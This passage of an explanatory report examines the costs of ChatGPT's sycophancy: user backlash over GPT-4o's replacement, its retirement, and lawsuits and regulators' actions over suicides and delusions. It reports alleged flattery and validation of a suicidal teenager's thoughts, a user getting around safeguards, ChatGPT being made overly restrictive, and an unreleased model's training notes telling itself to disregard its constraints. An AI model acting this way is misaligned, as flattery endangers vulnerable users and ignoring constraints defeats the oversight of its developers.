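For comparison, when Anthropic released Claude 4, positive Reddit posts rose by 5.3 points and negative posts fell by 10.5. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had a worse reception than GPT-5, with negative posts up 16 points, largely because of outages and errors during a sudden rush of new users. A bad reception on Reddit therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a model's personality.

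The comparison also leaves out some of the most relevant posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used only posts that mentioned a single model, so that it was clear which model each post was judging. This excluded any post that said GPT-4o was better than GPT-5. A post that praised GPT-4o could also count as positive even if its author was furious that the model was gone. Both rules could make the backlash look smaller than it was. On the other hand, people who post on AI forums are not typical ChatGPT users.

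These figures do not measure the reaction to the April update, because the study tracks the release of new models and OpenAI released the update under the existing name GPT-4o. Without an equivalent figure for April, the 10.3-point rise does not show that people disliked losing flattery more than they had disliked getting it. Researchers could calculate that figure, since the same collection of posts covers April 2025.

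### Why were people angry?

Users may have objected for at least four reasons: they had lost a warm companion, their working routines had broken, OpenAI had forced the change on them, or GPT-5 did some things worse. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, and found at least one reason in each of 22,879 posts. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

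| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 36.7% | Lost warmth |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% | Lost warmth or worse performance |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% | Forced change |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% | Worse performance |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25.2% | Not specific to any of the four |
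| Help with work and daily life, and shared history | 11.4% | Lost workflows |

These users most often complained about lost warmth, as did those in Lai's smaller sample. But few described what they missed as flattery. They wrote about trust, comfort and support without judgement, which are closer to validation than to praise. A user could, without contradiction, have laughed at ChatGPT in April for calling a soggy cereal café promising and missed its sympathy in August.

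Critics called GPT-5 cold, robotic and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models on psychological safety and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have noticed the loss of something else. An assistant can recognise that someone is upset and still decline to endorse their plan, and a person used to hearing "You did what's right for you" could easily find that cold.

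Users also cared about losing workflows, especially for writing and coding, but this was hard to separate from their attachment to the model. Nearly half of the posts that Lai classed as describing practical dependence also expressed an emotional bond. In Wu's data, 63% of posts that mentioned personal help or shared history also mentioned trust or the relationship.

Lai argues that the forced change turned private disappointment into a collective protest. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Of the posts that mentioned any loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Among posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", 52% used the language of rights.

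That last figure comes from 31 posts, 16 of which used the language of rights. Only 72 of the 1,482 posts explicitly described a loss of choice, although Lai's list of phrases probably missed some. The two measures are also close in meaning, since complaining that OpenAI took away a choice is close to claiming a right to choose. The pattern is plausible, but it doesn't show that people would have accepted GPT-5 quietly if OpenAI had left GPT-4o in the menu.

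Complaints about worse performance had some basis. GPT-5 was a group of models, and software called a router chose which one handled each message. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* explains that people who reached their usage limits got smaller versions. So the same person could get a strong answer in the morning and a weaker one in the afternoon. On Reddit, complaints about inconsistent behaviour and declining performance rose sharply after the release.

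Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5 was more accurate. On real ChatGPT conversations, its main model gave 44% fewer answers containing a major factual error than GPT-4o did. Some users may have cared more about creative writing than accuracy. Others may have thought GPT-5 less capable partly because it agreed with them less, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated a sycophantic model as more capable. A sincere complaint about a model's quality can therefore be a reaction to the loss of flattery.

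Like the August switch to GPT-5, the April rollback forced users onto a less flattering model, but it set off no comparable campaign. It is therefore unlikely that either the forced change or the reduced flattery was enough by itself to cause the August campaign. People had used the April update for only a few days, though, and the March version they got back was still flattering. By August they had had months to get used to GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was a bigger change.

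The other change came in February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o again, this time with two weeks' notice. By then the launch problems were six months old and users could choose among several personalities. Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around the removal date, though the second removal should have caused less trouble if surprise or a bad launch had been the main cause in August. For this small group, at least, attachment to one particular model seems to have been the strongest motive.

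### A safer model that was "not connecting"

For two months after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI continued to make ChatGPT more cautious. In September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked, so subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could lose it during those conversations. On 3 October the company updated the default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

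Outside experts generally agreed that the new model was safer. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that October, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the user's condition. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. This alarm seems to have been separate from the "code orange" that OpenAI had declared over sycophancy within the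 previous year.

The memo is the closest thing to inside evidence that a less flattering assistant hurt OpenAI. Americans had already been spending less time in the app since July, according to analytics data. But "not connecting" could refer to GPT-5's tone, its handling of sensitive conversations, the router or all three, and strong competition would have worried OpenAI in any case. The 5% growth target was also modest, since ChatGPT's weekly users had been growing by about 1.5% a week between August and October, enough to add 5% in just over three weeks. OpenAI may have expected growth to slow, or daily use may have been growing more slowly than weekly use.

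Altman had meanwhile decided that it was safe to make ChatGPT friendlier. In mid-October he wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that adults would soon be allowed to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Customers could also choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

Personality settings let users who dislike exclamation marks choose a different tone from users who enjoy them. The settings could also separate warmth from agreement, if the friendly personality objects to bad plans as often as the candid one does. OpenAI made a similar claim when it said that all the personalities it launched in August met its standard on sycophancy. But users who pick "friendly" because they want approval may still give a thumbs-up to approving responses, so the company has to keep checking each personality separately.

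OpenAI released the more conversational GPT-5.1 in November, and complaints on Reddit eased. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery that came from less anger rather than more enthusiasm. Posts about removed features, unreliability and censorship fell, while narrower complaints about the product increased. The warmer tone may have helped, but the anger would probably have faded anyway, because three months had passed since the August launch and subscribers had had GPT-4o back for most of that time.

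### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having announced the decision on 29 January. The model had been available there for 641 days and the default for 451 of them, the longest run of any model since the original. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. It is a share of all ChatGPT users, but only subscribers had regained access to the model in August, and they had to select it themselves. OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers that month. If 0.1% meant 900,000 people, all of them paying, they made up nearly 2% of subscribers. The true number was probably lower, because fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than in a week. Some people may also have stopped using GPT-4o after OpenAI began redirecting sensitive conversations.

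Even so, at least 98% of subscribers were not choosing GPT-4o on a typical day. This shows that very few missed the old model enough to find it in a menu. It doesn't prove that subscribers preferred the newer models, because many people will stay with whichever model is the default.

The people who did miss it mostly protested rather than left, as far as their posts show. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's chatbot. Lai also found few accounts of people moving in August, and suggests this was because users thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, which only OpenAI could provide. However, posts under a hashtag asking OpenAI to keep the model may undercount the people who left, since anyone who had cancelled and moved to Claude had less reason to post.

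After February, subscribers could no longer use GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which removed a reason to stay. OpenAI has not said how many of the model's remaining users cancelled their subscriptions. It could easily get a good estimate of how much the retirement increased cancellations by comparing those users' cancellation rate with that of similar subscribers who used newer models.

### Flattery in late 2026

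OpenAI still says that ChatGPT should disagree with people when it has good reason. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that the company is putting more emphasis on this so that ChatGPT will be more honest and stop automatically confirming mistaken or harmful ideas.

On 29 October OpenAI also revised the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This matters for sycophancy because the difficult cases are the common ones. Almost any model can be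 trained to reject a café that serves soggy cereal, but it is harder to train one to point out a single serious flaw in a reasonable business plan. The Model Spec's earlier ban on sycophancy had not prevented the April update.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased version of its Astra model had written notes to itself during training. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) includes one that was widely quoted: "You view your relationship to the user as one of equals." The model added that it should feel no obligation to be subservient. Such notes appeared 27 times, and in some the model told itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI reported them as misalignment, meaning that the model was pursuing aims its developers had not intended. The notes are not part of ChatGPT's personality settings, and people who complain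 about flattery are not asking for a model that feels free to ignore its users.

Some users were still complaining in September 2026 that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, and one of their remarks became the headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*. The writer tried five ways to get ChatGPT to flatter and agree, and concluded that the tests "told a different story".

The users and the writer could both be right. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, an earlier model, overpraised in about 15% of answers. If that rate held in everyday use, someone who asked ChatGPT 20 questions a day would get about three overpraising answers, while someone who asked five would have a 44% chance of seeing none.

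## Did lawsuits and regulators impose a cost later?

By December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco from ChatGPT users and bereaved families, and nine states had sued it separately. Sycophancy is one of the allegations in both groups. OpenAI has not lost any of the cases at trial, as far as public reports show, so nobody yet knows what they will cost. The April update can't have caused the best-known death, but OpenAI's statements about the update have become evidence.

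### The Raine family's complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who took his own life on 11 April that year. In their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they write that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about anxiety and thoughts of suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated those thoughts, gave him dangerous information and drew him away from his family.

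The Raines describe ChatGPT as "always validating". When Adam said that life was meaningless, it replied that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". The reply contains no compliment and nobody would have shared it as a joke, but a lonely teenager might have taken it for understanding.

The family argues that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make people depend on it. They blame features including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions," memory, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability and a tendency to prolong conversations. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

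The complaint contains seven claims, and sycophancy could matter differently to each. Under California law, a product has a design defect if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. A family can win such a claim without proving that the company was careless. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which dangers the company knew or could have known about, and a negligence claim depends on which dangers it should have foreseen.

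The family later filed the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, which focuses more on OpenAI's written rules. ChatGPT's guidelines had once required it to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec, under which the assistant should not "change or quit the conversation" when people discussed their mental health. In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care. The family acknowledges that the Model Spec still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, but argues that the instructions conflicted.

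This gives the Raines an argument that doesn't depend on sycophancy. Even a model that readily criticised business plans could harm someone in crisis if its rules required it to keep talking. The family also alleges that researchers, journalists and mental health professionals had warned OpenAI that GPT-4o was overly agreeable. That passage doesn't date the warnings, and only those from before 11 April could show what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive.

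### What the April episode can prove

The original complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The quote is from OpenAI's postmortem of 29 April and describes an update that OpenAI released 13 days after Adam died. The paragraph with the quote doesn't mention the timing, so a reader could easily assume that OpenAI was describing the model Adam had used.

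The April episode still has some bearing on his case, because Altman was including the March version when he called "the last couple" of GPT-4o updates too sycophantic. Adam subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, and OpenAI gave the March version to paying customers first, so he probably had it for about his last two weeks. But he had used ChatGPT for roughly seven months, and for most of that time he used earlier versions that Altman's remark did not cover.

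The postmortems could matter more in cases where the harm came later, because they show what OpenAI knew by then.

| Case | When the alleged harm occurred | Could the April update have contributed? | Had OpenAI already published its postmortems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Up to 11 April 2025 | No | No |
| Allan Brooks | From May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Suzanne Adams, killed by her son | Early August 2025 | For a few days at most | Yes, before the killing |
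| Mathias Habib | March and April 2026 | Very unlikely | Yes, almost a year earlier |

ChatGPT persuaded Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, that he was making mathematical discoveries. His suit is among those in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* coordination order (2026). Before his conversations began, OpenAI had written that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of harm, though Brooks would still have to show that ChatGPT caused the harm he suffered.

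OpenAI could also cite the episode in its favour, because it withdrew the faulty model within days and publicly explained the fault. Its return to the March version, which Altman had also criticised, weakens that argument.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI responded to the Raines in court on 25 November 2025. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI's argument that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death, Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to it. The company pointed out that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information.

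The company also disputed the family's account, telling the court that a full reading of the chats showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide*. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company said Adam had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts from before he used the chatbot, and was taking medication that could make such thoughts worse. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

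In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI offered the family its sympathy and said the complaint had quoted the chats selectively. It had given the court the transcripts under seal, out of respect for Adam's privacy. In December it added that the family wanted only some of the transcripts to stay sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. Until more of them are public, outsiders can't judge which side has quoted them more fairly.

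The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). This is a good answer to the terms-of-use argument, because OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should respond to people with suicidal thoughts and so clearly expected such people to use it.

The argument about Adam's medical history is stronger, because the family's own amended complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But the Raines claim that GPT-4o's design was a substantial factor in his death, not the only one, and that could be true even if he was already ill.

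OpenAI also offered a technical explanation on the day the Raines sued, writing that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The *GPT-5 System Card* supports this. The family notes that GPT-4o got a perfect score on one category of self-harm tests with single messages, but 73.5% with conversations of several turns. The Raines accept that safeguards weaken this way but call it a distraction from OpenAI's decision to drop the old refusal rule. If OpenAI is right, fixing sycophancy would not have been enough to protect Adam, because the model's safeguards could still have failed after hundreds of messages.

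### From one lawsuit to 33

More families and users sued on 6 November 2025. In one of the new cases, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The suits accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing a "sycophantic, psychologically manipulative, addictive" version of its chatbot, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

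The plaintiffs' lawyers soon asked for a single judge to manage the cases. Their motion discussed eight cases, five of them over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Those who died were aged 16 to 48, and only two were minors, so the parental controls OpenAI announced after the Raines sued would not have helped most of them.

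In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself. The estate claims that ChatGPT agreed with her son, and Adams is not said to have used it herself.

A California court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, says the cases came from several counties and raised common questions of law and fact. Coordination puts one judge in charge of the shared work before trial and doesn't imply that the judge thinks the plaintiffs are right.

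That month, OpenAI said it expected more cases. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances. In June, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of Alice Carrier, and the *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists the same seven claims as the Raines' complaint. In October, lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco, including the one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

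With Mathias's case, the litigation has moved beyond GPT-4o. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas without being asked and romanticised death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Mathias first expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, more than a month after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. If his father is right, replacing that model did not remove the danger. The allegation is also only partly about sycophancy, because introducing dark ideas goes beyond agreeing with a user.

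The 33 coordinated cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability for defective products. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product and that OpenAI chose to prioritize emotional intimacy over safety. If the judge agrees with OpenAI, the families would have to rely more on proving negligence, and what the company learned in April 2025 would matter more.

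In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the cases in state court would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned where and when the case should be heard, so it is little indication of who will win.

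### How many people came to harm?

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025).

The count includes only cases that reporters found, so the true number could be far higher, and it is not a rate. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the crises, because some people who are already becoming ill will talk to a chatbot, just as they might search the web or call a friend. The count doesn't isolate the effect of the April update either.

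ChatGPT has so many users that some tragedies would follow conversations with it even if it were harmless. In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. The Raines cite this estimate in their amended complaint as evidence of an epidemic, but Altman seems to have assumed that a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week use ChatGPT. If so, the figure would be the same whether the chatbot had prevented deaths, caused them or made no difference.

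To measure the effect of sycophancy, researchers would need to compare similar people who used more and less agreeable versions of the model. OpenAI's A/B tests may have produced some of this data, but severe crises are probably too rare for those tests to measure.

### What officials demanded

Officials first focused on children. On 5 September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for young people (AP News, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, 2025). They had unusual leverage because both could regulate OpenAI as a nonprofit and the company wanted to restructure. They let the restructuring go ahead that October after OpenAI accepted safety conditions.

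Also in September, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from keeping users engaged. The FTC was concerned with chatbots that behave like friends or confidants, and did not treat sycophancy as a separate issue. It uses this kind of order to gather information, and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

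California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. The law covers some of the worst situations in which a chatbot might agree with a user, but it doesn't prohibit excessive agreement.

In December 2025, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies specifically about sycophancy, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They wanted the companies to reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*.

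The letter described sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, much as OpenAI had explained the April update. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) reports that the attorneys general called such outputs "dark patterns", the term Goedecke had used in his blog post that spring. It also reports their warning that the outputs might already be illegal under state laws on defective products and warnings. They asked for independent audits of models for signs of sycophancy or delusion, according to Analytics Insight, and for a response by 16 January 2026. The letter can't force a company to accept an audit, but a company that received it may find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problem.

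The letter also went to Anthropic, Apple and several makers of companion apps, so OpenAI shared the embarrassment with its competitors. A customer who read about the letter would have had no obvious reason to switch to one of them.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent.

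The states use sycophancy to support the first of these charges. They present it, together with ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. The best public evidence for this is the A/B test in which users of the April update reportedly came back more often, but that result doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended to use flattery to make people dependent.

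The states may also find parts of their case easier to prove than the families do, because they can argue that OpenAI misled consumers in general without having to show what caused a particular person's death. Many of their claims also resemble those that states settled with Meta in August 2026, which gives them a recent model to follow.

### Why this cost does not depend on annoyance

Damage to a brand usually grows with the number of people who notice a fault and care about it. Legal costs depend much more on how badly the fault hurts someone. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in 2026, so 33 lawsuits amount to about one for every 27 million users. A survey would never detect a group that small, and no published user count would change if everyone in it stopped using ChatGPT.

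Lawsuits over an update could cost a company far more than cancelled subscriptions, as some invented figures show. If a flattering update annoyed five million people and one in a hundred of them cancelled a $20 subscription for a month, the company would lose $1 million. If 33 injured users or families each won $5 million, it would lose $165 million, even if everyone else had enjoyed the update.

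Obvious flattery may be less dangerous to a person than flattery they don't notice, because people can discount praise they find ridiculous. The people in these lawsuits allegedly trusted what ChatGPT told them.

Public mockery led OpenAI to explain itself, and the Raines' lawyers quoted the explanation four months later. Other companies may conclude that saying less about their mistakes is safer, which would leave users and researchers worse informed.

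Legal and safety concerns can also make a product less attractive to other customers. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health issues, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without such problems. He did not blame the lawsuits, and OpenAI had other reasons to protect people in distress. But some customers who had never complained about flattery or been harmed by it got a version of ChatGPT they liked less.

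The lawsuits do not seem to have deterred investors, at least at first. The Raines' complaint puts OpenAI's value at $300 billion around the time of Adam's death, and the company was worth $500 billion by the time it answered them in court that November. Investors may have expected the cases to fail, or expected OpenAI to earn far more than it would have to pay.
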